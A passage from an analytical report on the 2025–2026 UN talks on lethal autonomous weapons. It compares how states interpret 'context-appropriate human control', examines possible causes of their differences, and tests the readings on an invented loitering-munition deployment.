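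A state's agreement to the structure is therefore weak evidence of which weapons it would give up. China's first tier may cover almost no weapons, while a first tier based on human control could include weapons that armies already use.

The 2026 elements keep a two-tier outline. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland's delegate said on 3 September that his preliminary view was that the draft met one of his tests, "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The Group later removed the prohibition on using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The adopted prohibitions, which form the first tier, mostly cover weapons and attacks that were already unlawful.

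The two-tier structure fared worse at the Review Conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a closed-door meeting on the final night, where the draft mandate was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were removed that night. The Group's task for 2027 and 2028 is now to "elaborate" an instrument. That wording still allows a two-tier text, but states that want one can no longer cite the mandate in support.

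### A prohibition on weapons without human control

Suppose a navy fields a munition whose user cannot limit where it searches, and which no one can adjust or recall after launch. The munition has not yet harmed a civilian. States disagree about whether the navy has already broken the law, or should be treated as if it had.

Ireland would prohibit the munition itself. At the May 2025 consultation, it said that all weapon systems need context-appropriate human control and judgement, and that systems that fail to meet the criteria should be banned. The November 2024 draft contained a similar prohibition.

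Supporters of this view argue that the duties of proportionality and precaution fall on people, who cannot carry them out if circumstances change and no one can influence the munition. They also argue that a rule against unlawful attacks alone would apply only after the harm was done, whereas a ban on the weapon applies when a state decides whether to build or buy it. Austria accepted that this would be a new concept, but replied that it is the role of states to develop the law. It cited the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in which states adopted special rules to address a humanitarian problem. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, added that those who drafted the CCW around 1980 had not imagined weapons with this much autonomy.

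The United States replied that neither treaty nor customary law contains such a rule, and that states mean different things by "human control". A ban on weapons that lack it would therefore cover different weapons in different countries. South Korea was more open to new rules but shared the concern about clarity, and asked for at least a footnote or a one-page explanation of the phrase.

That objection is strong against a prohibition without criteria, but adding criteria would weaken it. Article 36, a British disarmament organisation named after the legal-review rule, described human control as an "overarching shorthand" for more specific obligations. Austria suggested an annex of best practices. If the ban specified, for example, that users must be able to limit a weapon's area and duration of operation, engineers could check the navy's munition before anyone used it. It is harder to say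 whether such a ban would also cover weapons that do little harm, such as a defensive system on a ship far from civilian traffic. Ireland would require less direct control where few civilians are present.

### Control as a means of obeying existing law

Australia accepted the compromise phrase but denied that any treaty or customary rule makes human control a separate requirement. It sees control as a means of complying with humanitarian law. On this view, the munition would be unlawful if it were inherently indiscriminate or if someone used it in an unlawful attack, but not simply because no one could recall it. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper on human control by the research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), starts from the similar position that LAWS do not in principle violate international law.

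This view is attractive because it focuses on what happens to people. A pilot in full control of a bomb can still drop it on a hospital, and an automatic safeguard may prevent such a strike without anyone controlling it at the time. If the purpose is to protect civilians, the law should set rules for attacks and let armed forces choose the combination of training, testing, limits and supervision that prevents unlawful ones. The United States also argued that spelling out existing rules and specific measures would be clearer than introducing a new umbrella term.

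Critics can answer that if human control is only a means of ensuring compliance, a state may choose another means that works. A state could field a munition that operates without human control, cite excellent test results, and say that it had ensured compliance. Other states might not find out that this was wrong until after an unlawful strike.

The force of this criticism depends on whether human control is necessary for compliance or only useful. The United Kingdom agreed with the United States that humanitarian law does not expressly require human control, but called it "essential" for compliance. Taken literally, this would make it unlawful to use any weapon that permits no human control. The result would be nearly the same as under the explicit ban Ireland wants, except that the British rule would follow from existing law. The United States called control one measure among several, which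 leaves open the possibility of lawful use without it.

The 2026 elements describe control and human judgement as means of complying with the law, calling for them "to ensure compliance". Türkiye tried to narrow the elements' legal effect further before the Group adopted them. Its delegate said that "must" in the text reflects only a state's existing obligations, which vary with the treaties it has joined. She added that Türkiye's acceptance did not mean it recognised these provisions as settled customary law, which would bind states regardless of treaties.

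### Russia's claim of national discretion

Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It regards human control as important for ensuring compliance with that law, but would let each state decide what form the control takes. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that LAWS could offer large humanitarian advantages, according to the United Nations transcript.

In May 2025 Russia listed several means of human control: limits on types of target, duration, area and scale, as well as timely intervention, deactivation and testing in real operational conditions. Many treaty supporters want the same measures, but Russia rejects an outside rule about which of them a state must use.

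There is a reasonable argument for letting states choose their own control measures. A missile shield, a torpedo and a loitering munition need different kinds of control, and armies organise their command differently. International law often sets a result and lets states decide how to achieve it. A fixed list of measures could also become outdated as weapons change, or require a recall link that an enemy could exploit.

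Austria replied that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would harm legal clarity. States can have flexibility about the form of control without each being the final judge of whether its chosen form is enough. A common rule could require that people be able to limit a weapon's effects and still let an army choose between a timer, a boundary and a radio link. Under the Russian position, the navy could say that testing was its form of control over the munition, and other states would have no agreed standard for challenging that claim.

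Russia and the United States both oppose a treaty, but the American argument conflicts with Russia's position. The United States rejected the umbrella phrase partly because its application would vary "depending on the state and its policies", and wanted a unified understanding based on detailed measures. Russia presents that variation as a state's right. The United States might accept a non-binding document with a common list of measures, but Russia would probably want each measure to remain optional.

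### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

None of these three positions settles whether states should forbid a particular class of autonomous weapons even when someone controls them. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed a ban on developing or using LAWS that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The wording about triggers closely follows the Ottawa Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would cover a munition that looks for the shape and heat of a walking human, but not one that looks for tanks, because its target profile describes the vehicle, even though the munition may kill the crew.

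The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. A soldier stops being a lawful target when wounded or surrendering, and the only sign may be a dropped rifle or a raised hand. A weapon that misses that sign may also violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids killing those who surrender. The ICRC's other reasons are that, once the weapons exist, armed groups might acquire or modify them and police forces might use them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary.

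States that rely on existing law can object that combatants are lawful targets and that some front lines have no civilians left. An autonomous weapon aimed at people there might be no less discriminating than artillery. This addresses the concern about civilians in those places, but not the concern about surrender, because soldiers can surrender on any front line. Here too the ICRC intends to go beyond existing law, so its proposal is not refuted by the fact that current law permits such attacks.

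China's proposed definition would have limited the text to systems designed primarily to kill people. The ICRC wants to ban a similar group, weapons that target people, but it also wants to regulate other autonomous weapons.

Support for the ban comes most clearly from outside governments. The UN Secretary-General has called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", in a report quoted by *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*. Stop Killer Robots criticised the Review Conference's mandate for delaying prohibitions on anti-personnel systems, according to JURIST. The ICRC renewed the call for a specific prohibition in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post published on 3 December.

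The level of support among states is harder to establish. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November that support a binding instrument, but some of them may not want this ban in it. None of the Chair's drafts that the ICRC was asking states to preserve in August contained such a ban. After the September 2025 session, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* called the ban critical for protecting civilians but said its absence was unlikely to be resolved in the near term.

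## Why states read the principle differently

Governments rarely explain in public why they read human control strictly or loosely. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), which drew on confidential interviews with officials from every UN regional group, found that states consider many factors, including geopolitics, domestic politics and the legitimacy of the process, but seldom mention them in the talks. The debate can therefore look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

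Because there is so little direct testimony about why states read the principle as they do, we can only test possible causes indirectly. If a factor causes a reading, states that share the factor should tend to share the reading, and the factor should predate the reading. None of the usual explanations holds for every state, though several explain particular disputes well.

### Who has joined Additional Protocol I

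Additional Protocol I contains the most detailed treaty rules on how to plan and carry out an attack. According to Varella, Austria told the May 2025 consultation that Article 57(2) of the Protocol already links control to predictability. If treaty obligations explain why states read the principle differently, parties to the Protocol would probably ask for more human control than other states.

The Protocol has 175 parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye have not signed it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. This seems at first to match the positions states took in September 2026, when the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye all wanted looser wording on at least some points. Türkiye made the connection itself, saying that "must" in the elements reflects only a state's existing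 obligations, which depend on the treaties it has joined.

Pakistan is also outside the Protocol, but it holds one of the strictest legal views. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that Pakistan, Austria and the ICRC consider human control and judgement an implicit requirement of humanitarian law, whereas the United States considers them useful guidance on how to comply. Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Australia are all parties to the Protocol, but none reads the law as strictly as Pakistan does.

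Six of the ten states compared earlier are parties to the Protocol: Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, Austria and Brazil. Of these, only Austria and Brazil firmly asked that people remain able to act on a new judgement after launch. Of the four non-parties, only Pakistan did. These counts are no evidence of a link between being a party and making this request, though ten states are too few to rule one out.

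There is also a legal reason to expect only a weak link between joining the Protocol and a state's position on human control. Distinction, proportionality and precautions bind non-parties as customary law, so a state outside the Protocol must still follow the main rules on attacks. Nor does the United States base its argument on being a non-party. Its delegation said that neither treaty nor custom requires human control as such, and Australia, which is a party, agreed.

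A state's membership in the Protocol and its position on autonomous weapons could also share a cause. In an article on India's resistance to the Additional Protocols, The Wire attributes such caution about humanitarian treaties to domestic politics, geopolitical concerns and the burden of the obligations. A government might stay out of the Protocol and resist new rules on autonomous weapons for these same reasons. Persuading it to ratify the Protocol would then be as hard as persuading it to accept the new rules.

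### National policies on autonomy

Defence ministries had written rules on autonomy before the Group drafted its elements, and a delegation has reason not to agree to anything that contradicts its own ministry's rules. If this explains why states read the principle differently, their positions in Geneva should resemble their older national documents.

The resemblance is closest for the United States. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, before the CCW talks began, and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. It also said the appropriate level may differ even between two functions of the same weapon.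 The US delegation took much the same position in 2025 and 2026.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two kinds of human control in the 2012 directive. The first concerns design. The weapon must have the features that commanders and operators need to exercise judgement. The second, which the study calls a "finger on the button", concerns time. The weapon must complete its engagements within the period its commander and operator intended, or stop or request more input from the operator. The 2023 version extends this rule to the intended geographic area. A loitering munition that reached the end of its ten kilometres of road would have to break off or request input. If it broke off by itself, that would be an automated measure of the kind the US delegation defended in Geneva.

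The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Paragraph 25 of the 2026 report excludes weapons from its scope on nearly the same grounds, when personnel have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". This similarity may reflect American influence on the draft, although other states also wanted to exclude ordinary guided missiles.

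The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets, without mentioning identification, yet the US delegation wanted identification in the Group's description. This was probably because the directive exempts mines by name, and adding identification would have kept simple contact mines out of the Group's description too. National policy was a better guide to the result the delegation wanted than to the wording it wanted.

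American rhetoric has changed more than the directive. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 2025 slogan, "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality". But the 2023 directive was still in force in March 2026. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has tightened its oversight and now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of such weapons through 2029, and notification whenever the Pentagon grants a waiver.

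British policy also predates the Chair's draft, which it resembles. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that this could mean either real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. The Chair's draft used "context-appropriate" about two years later, and the United Kingdom supported the phrase. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but said France could develop partially autonomous ones under conditions. This is consistent with France's emphasis in Geneva on the framework that people define before a mission.

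India's policy does less to explain its position. According to NDTV, its framework for trustworthy AI in defence rests on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Human control is not one of the five, although India's ambassador told a UN meeting in June 2026 that human judgement and oversight must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle". In September India objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear, although a ministry that assesses transparency presumably needs a working definition of both. The framework also doesn't explain India's 2023 vote against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, because India did not launch the framework until October 2024.

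China's statements to the Group are the main public source on its views, as Gerald Mako notes in his article for the Lieber Institute, and China reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its position in Geneva reflects the instructions that Chinese officers receive.

### Weapons in service

States may read the principle differently simply to protect weapons they own. Bruun and colleagues explain the arguments over definitions this way, tracing them to "vested interests" in the scope of the Group's work and in which weapons a future instrument should exclude.

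Each of the six states in the table has deployed, tested or supplied a weapon that performs, or is said to perform, some of the relevant functions by itself.

| State | Weapon and date | What the weapon reportedly does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Trophy, a system that protects tanks; first interception in combat in March 2011 | Detects an incoming rocket or missile and fires at it |
| South Korea | SGR-A1 sentry gun; trial on the border with North Korea in 2010 | Detects and tracks people; the manufacturer said a person had to approve firing |
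| Türkiye | Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone; Libya, March 2020 | Attacks without a data link, according to a UN panel of experts; the manufacturer denied that it attacks without an operator |
| Ukraine | Saker Scout drone; 2023 | Finds and attacks vehicles; the manufacturer said Ukraine had used this mode on a small scale |
| Russia | V2U attack drone; 2025 | Searches for and selects targets, according to Ukrainian military intelligence |
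| United States | LUCAS one-way attack drone; Iran, February 2026 | Navigates to a target and explodes on impact |

This evidence is uneven, because manufacturers have products to sell and Ukrainian intelligence was describing an enemy's weapon. The American case comes from *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026), which presents it as proof that the challenges are no longer theoretical but mentions only autonomous navigation. If planners chose the target before launch, the drone falls outside paragraph 25, however far it flew by itself. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports the use of "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, but a person usually still chooses such weapons' targets.

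Existing arsenals help explain the arguments about scope. The United States and South Korea, neither of which has joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, wanted to exclude rudimentary mines. India, Japan and Singapore warned that leaving out identification could bring guided missiles into the Group's work. Czechia was concerned about air defences and systems like Trophy.

The United Kingdom is an exception. Bruun and colleagues list it among the states that considered "identify" unnecessary because selecting a target already includes identifying it. Yet the Royal Air Force has had the Brimstone missile since 2005, which can search an area for vehicles that match a stored profile. A government concerned only with protecting its arsenal would probably have insisted on the narrower description, as others did.

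A state's arsenal explains less about what it means by human control. If weapons generally determined that meaning, it should have changed as the weapons did. But the central phrase of US policy dates from 2012, and China's five conditions for an unacceptable weapon have stayed the same since 2022, while both countries have fielded far more autonomous weapons. Türkiye may be an exception. In September 2026 it argued that a weapon should be able to continue its mission if an enemy jams the link, which is the ability the UN panel attributed to the Turkish-made Kargu-2 six years earlier.

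### Defence industries and rival armed forces

Liu and Harjani attribute the disagreement to geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries. Companies take no part in the Group's decisions, but Liu and Harjani see a clear divide between states that have large arms industries and earn a good deal from exports, and states that only buy weapons. They say the exporting states have raised concerns indirectly by warning that the Group could hamper innovation and access to technology.

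The states that pushed hardest for a treaty fit this account, since none of them is among the ten largest arms exporters. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of the push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

The larger exporters do not all fit this pattern. France was the world's second-largest arms exporter in 2020–2024, and Germany and Italy were also in the top ten, but all three joined the Irish-led call for a strict negotiating mandate. India is one of the world's largest arms importers, but it opposes early negotiation of binding rules and makes the argument that Liu and Harjani associate with exporters. According to NDTV, India's ambassador asked for "equitable access" to AI and warned against stigmatising the technology.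 An importer may want access to foreign weapons as much as an exporter wants customers, especially if it is trying to build its own arms industry.

Some exporters may also expect to gain from strict rules. A company that already tests its weapons thoroughly and builds in a recall link might welcome a standard that its cheaper competitors can't meet. Finding out which way industry pushed each government would require examining particular firms and contracts.

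Rivalry is the more familiar explanation. BTW Media reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both accepted it. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the same fear, that a state restricting its own forces may give an advantage to a less conscientious enemy.

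The United States and Russia say that existing law is enough. If doubt about others' compliance were their only reason for opposing stricter rules, one would expect them to at least say that they want restraint and ask for assurance that others will comply. They may have private doubts about each other's compliance, and it is easier to call a rule unnecessary than to accuse a negotiating partner of planning to cheat. But their public arguments do not show that either would accept stricter rules if the other did.

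States under immediate military threat also respond in different ways. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Ukraine and South Korea among the signatories of the A Coruña declaration, although Ukraine was at war and South Korea faces a heavily armed neighbour. The declaration isn't binding, so signing committed them to little. Finland is a better test of whether a threat leads a state to reject regulation. It left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, but it also joined Brazil's statement of September 2025 in favour of negotiations on autonomous weapons. In the last session it opposed some of Ireland's wording on control after launch. Finland seems to have judged each type of weapon separately, and the threat did not lead it to reject regulation altogether.

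Pakistan has nuclear weapons, a large army and a long conflict with India, in which both sides used drones in May 2025. It still called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, before the CCW talks began, and joined Brazil's statement in 2025, although rivalry is usually expected to make states wary of restrictions. One plausible reason is that India has a much larger economy. A state that expects to fall behind in an arms race may gain from limits that bind both sides, so the same rivalry could lead India to resist a treaty and Pakistan to seek one. Years of American drone strikes on its territory may also have made Pakistan more concerned about remote and automated killing.

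This saves the explanation but makes it less useful for prediction. If rivalry can make one state want loose rules and its opponent want strict ones, knowing that two states are rivals is not enough to predict either position. An analyst would also need to know which of them expects to be ahead, and governments do not publish that estimate.

### Wording that both sides can accept

A delegation that would block a clear rule may accept a vague one that it can interpret in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. Each government can tell its ministries that it conceded nothing, and the talks continue. If negotiators are bargaining this way, contested wording should become vaguer as a deadline approaches, and states should interpret the wording they adopt in conflicting ways.

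At the Review Conference of November 2026, according to Løvold, a majority initially backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the text were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that is not agreed. Delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what that was.

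During the night, the proposed legal form changed back to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. By about two in the morning, it was only "an instrument". The adopted mandate also leaves the legal form open, so supporters and opponents of a treaty can both accept it without changing their minds.

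In September, the wording "control and human judgement" in the passage on human control was acceptable both to states that wanted "human" to apply to both nouns and to states that wanted to separate the two. In a statement before adoption, Türkiye publicly gave a narrow meaning to a phrase that other states had accepted in the hope of a broader one.

According to Sari in EJIL: Talk!, the Chair chose the vaguer phrase "operating together" to avoid terms that delegations might understand differently. If Sari is right that it covers more equipment than the old phrase, the Chair accidentally introduced a new ambiguity while removing the original one.

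Bargaining can also remove a rule altogether. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that the US and Russia had forced several safeguards out of a draft UN agreement, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the negotiations and on documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). This is stronger evidence of who was responsible for the removals than the formal debates provide, though those debates show that India and Israel also objected to parts of the draft.

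Opponents of new law sometimes prefer precise language, as the United States did when it favored detailed measures over a single broad phrase. A government that expects others to accuse it of violations may want precise rules because it can show that it has followed them.

Consensus bargaining explains how a difference survives in an agreed text better than it explains where the difference came from. The United States preferred the word "judgment" before the CCW discussed autonomous weapons. Vagueness also occurs without a consensus rule. The REAIM declarations, which states could decline to endorse, use broad expressions such as "appropriate human involvement". But the consensus rule makes clarity harder to achieve, because a delegation that insists on settling what a word means may lose the whole paragraph.

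### Translation between UN languages

The CCW is equally authentic in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and a new protocol would probably be too. The word "control" could cause trouble, because in English it commonly means the power to direct something, while the French *contrôle* and the Russian *kontrol* often mean checking or supervision. French has *maîtrise* and Russian has *upravlenie* for something closer to command. So a weapon that someone monitors but cannot redirect might more easily count as under *contrôle* than under "control".

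Translation probably does not explain the disagreement, because states that share a language also disagree. Ireland, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand all work in English, and their readings range from a ban on weapons without adequate control to the view that no separate requirement exists. France and Russia both use the looser word, but France asks for more than Russia does. Russia lists testing as a control measure, which fits the looser meaning, but Australia and the United Kingdom also count testing or similar measures, although they work in English.

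Delegations also disputed English words such as "provided" and "feasible" mainly because of their legal consequences. The United Kingdom's complaint that "functionally integrated" had no understood definition can't have been a translation problem. Translation may matter more later, if a court or a commission of inquiry has to apply a protocol whose equally authoritative language versions conflict.

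### Old differences or new ones?

The 2019 guiding principles allowed human-machine interaction "at various stages of the life cycle" and made its extent depend on factors such as the operational context. Israel could read "various stages" as covering human judgement during a weapon's design, while Austria could read it as covering control during an engagement. Neither had to say how much human involvement at one stage could make up for its absence at another.

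*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) quotes an annex to the Group's 2018 report, according to which concepts such as "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" needed further elaboration and clarification. Eight years after that report, delegations were still arguing about the words "control" and "judgment".

From 2024 the Group had a draft instrument, so delegations had to comment on particular words instead of simply affirming a principle. A state that had accepted "various stages" in 2019 now had to decide whether a commander must be able to recall a weapon. Participation was also broad. Automated Decision Research recorded statements by 49 countries in March 2026, and 53 had spoken in the formal meetings by the last morning of the final session in September. Russia, the United States and South Korea each spoke at least ten times in that session. The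 differences between states would have become more visible even if no government had changed its mind.

Some positions have moved closer, as South Africa's shift towards more flexible rules showed. Bruun and colleagues found growing support for the two-tier approach in 2025, and most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Liu and Harjani saw agreement emerging in March 2026 on including target identification, though they thought a compromise on lethality had become less likely. Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* goes further, finding much common ground beneath the different phrasing in three areas that could provide a technical basis for rules. The campaign has an interest in showing that a treaty is within reach, but none of the ten states compared earlier demands constant direct control, which supports part of its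 argument.

Measuring the trend properly would require studies that code statements from different years in the same way. The existing studies measure different things:

- PAX's *Convergence* (2019) mapped European positions from statements at the March 2019 session. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, had published similar reports in 2017 and 2018. The series covers only Europe, where views on human control were already fairly close.
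- Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) analysed the language of 43 CCW documents, with a focus on meaningful human control. They chose the documents deliberately and did not draw a random sample, so they treat their word counts as indications of relationships and not as exact measurements.
- The InterAgency Institute's *Human Control Deadlocks on the GGE on LAWS* coded everything delegations said about human control in 2024. Stop Killer Robots paid for the project.

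The last of these has the most useful method. The researchers searched all the discussions for terms such as "human control", "human judgment", "human operator" and "chain of command", then removed the sentences unrelated to the subject. They sorted the rest by aspect of control (who exercises it, over what, when and how), using a scheme from a 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC. They scored each relevant statement 4 for support, 3 for a proposal that depends on that aspect of control, 2 for an objection with a solution, 1 for an objection without one, and 0 for opposition. They gave unclear and irrelevant statements separate codes. The coders could not see which delegation had spoken, so a reputation for obstruction could not influence the score.

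Each score measures support for one aspect of control, not overall strictness. A delegation that wants the commander to exercise control but objects to naming the operator could score 4 on the first aspect and 0 on the second. The keyword search can also miss relevant statements, such as a request for a weapon that someone can "recall", if they contain none of the listed terms. The project's public repository contains the method and the statements but no totals by state. Even with totals, one year of statements could not show a trend. That would require applying the same scheme to the debates of 2019 and 2026, preferably with coders who did not know the year either.

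Votes suggest that states' political positions have moved apart since 2024, mainly because of the United States. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation objected that the new resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Mako records that the United States also voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, although it had not opposed the one in 2023. It declined to endorse the A Coruña text as well, after supporting the earlier REAIM documents.

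These votes concern whether the United Nations should develop rules, and a government can change its view on that without changing what it understands by human control. The American directive is the best evidence that this happened, since its central wording stayed the same while the votes changed. Most of the differences over the meaning of control visible in 2026 therefore appear to be old ones that detailed drafting exposed. The United States and the majority have, however, moved further apart on whether to write common rules about it.

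## How the same weapon can pass or fail under different readings

The following deployment and its figures are invented. An army sends 20 loitering munitions to search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for six hours. Their target profile is armoured vehicles. One operator supervises them from a ground station. When a munition finds a match, the operator's screen shows an image and a countdown, and the munition dives when the countdown ends unless the operator presses a veto button. The operator can also recall one munition or the whole group.

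The army tested the munition and completed a legal review before buying it. On the morning of the attack, a commander chose the area, the hours and the target profile after viewing images from a survey drone. If a munition loses its radio link during the countdown, it continues its attack.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published scenarios that governments can use for the same kind of comparison. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) sets many of them in a fictional war between two states, Alpha and Beta. One involves an attack on a convoy, and another the guarding of a road where it is unclear who is a civilian. The compendium leaves out national doctrine, rules of engagement and specific weapons so that each government can add its own, and it gives no legal conclusions. According to UNODA,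 UNIDIR scheduled four workshops on the scenarios for delegates during the last session of the talks. The invented deployment instead keeps the weapon and the orders fixed and changes only the reading of human control.

### Thirty seconds and one false match

Suppose each munition proposes six engagements an hour. Twenty munitions then make 120 proposals an hour, which leaves the operator at most 30 seconds for each. The operator must also watch a map and answer a radio, so the time available is shorter in practice. Proposals don't arrive at even intervals either. If they arrive at random at the same average rate, about 26 per cent of 30-second periods will contain two or more proposals (1 − 2/e).

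This rate falls with each attack, because a munition explodes on its first strike. After ten strikes, the operator has a minute for each proposal. The operator would face 120 proposals an hour all day, or 720 in total, only if they vetoed nearly all of them. The pressure is probably worst in the first ten minutes, when all 20 munitions are in the air and each makes its first proposal.

Suppose also that there are 200 civilian vehicles in the area and that the software wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of them. The commander should then expect one false match (200 × 0.005). If the vehicles are evenly spread, half the area contains 100 of them, and the expected number falls to 0.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match falls less sharply, from about 63 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) to about 39 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

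Real traffic is rarely spread so evenly. If the remaining half includes the only town and 160 of the vehicles, the expected number of false matches is 0.8, so halving the search area reduces it by only a fifth. The estimate also depends on the same 200 vehicles staying all day. If new traffic replaces them every hour, the munitions will encounter 1,200 vehicles in six hours, and the expected number of false matches will rise to six.

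A false match might not lead to a strike, because the operator may veto it. But the 0.5 per cent includes only recognition errors, so it leaves out cases such as an armoured ambulance that fits the target profile but is protected by law.

### Four verdicts on the veto setting

A government that looks for human control over the weapon's whole life cycle would first look at what people did before the launch. Engineers wrote the matching software, testers measured its errors, reviewers approved the munition and a commander set the search area. If human decisions at any of these stages are enough, the deployment passes easily. If every stage must include real control, the last stage, when one person has 30 seconds per target, is a problem because that person may not control very much.

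The test reports could also change this verdict. An error rate measured on a desert range is weak evidence of the error rate on farmland full of tractors. The ICRC wanted the Group to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", partly because it considered such testing essential to meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch noted that the final report no longer refers to design and development, so a state that wanted to challenge the army over the munition's design would now have less agreed language to cite.

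The deployment is less likely to pass if people must exercise control in the particular attack. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and singling out the actual object. The commander can do some of this in the morning for armoured vehicles as a class. But nobody can single out a particular vehicle before a munition has found it, so Sari concludes that an attacker cannot complete the duty when activating the weapon. He says the ICRC takes the stricter view that the operator must complete verification before launch, which would seem to rule out a search of 400 square kilometres.

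On Sari's account, the operator could still help finish the verification during the countdown, given enough time. Suppose checking the image and map properly takes a minute. In the first ten minutes, the operator can examine ten of the 20 proposals, and the other ten munitions dive without anyone having checked their targets. If the first few proposals are all tanks, the operator has little reason to look hard at the next one. The deployment therefore fails under this reading at its starting rate, even though the veto button works. With five munitions instead of 20, the operator would have two minutes for each proposal, and the deployment could pass.

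The setting for a lost link supports the same conclusion, because the munition goes ahead with an attack if the enemy jams the radio and the operator can't respond. The research service of the German Bundestag examined what makes a person's part in an engagement decision effective control. Its criteria include understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring and effective means of intervention, and it discusses lost links and swarms separately. Even an operator who understood the munition thoroughly would fail the intervention criterion whenever the link was down.

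For a government that sees control only as a means of complying with IHL, the 30 seconds matter if they affect who gets hurt. It would ask what the commander could reasonably expect and which precautions were feasible. If the survey showed the enemy's armour in the northern half, searching the southern half as well would be hard to defend, because leaving it out would have sacrificed little and might have halved the risk. If nobody knew where the armour was, the larger area might be justified.

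Sari points out that the proportionality rule applies to attacks on military objectives, so the attacker has to verify the target first. The commander therefore can't settle the matter by weighing one wrecked civilian car against the value of several tanks. For the expected false match, the main question is whether the army did enough to verify its targets and avoid an indiscriminate attack.

Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. If pilots searching the same area would probably have hit two civilian vehicles, the munitions compare well. The deployment could pass on this reading in a thinly populated area, after a recent survey and realistic tests. Two governments could still reach different conclusions from the same facts. Earlier UNIDIR research, summarised in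 the compendium, found that many disagreements over how humanitarian law applies to LAWS are old disagreements about legal interpretation that these weapons amplify.

Under national discretion, there was enough control if the army followed its own orders. Suppose those orders require testing, a fixed area and a time limit. The army has taken all three measures, so the deployment passes, and it would pass even if the operator had ignored the screen. It would fail if the munitions searched for a seventh hour. The same deployment would fail before take-off in a neighbouring army whose orders limited each operator to five munitions. Humanitarian law would still apply to each attack by either army, but neither could judge the other by its own limit on operators.

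### One setting changed

Now a technician changes one setting in the ground station. The munition still finds a vehicle, sends an image and starts a countdown, but it attacks only if the operator presses "approve". If the countdown ends without an answer, the munition discards the match and keeps searching. The aircraft, warhead, camera and flight path stay the same.

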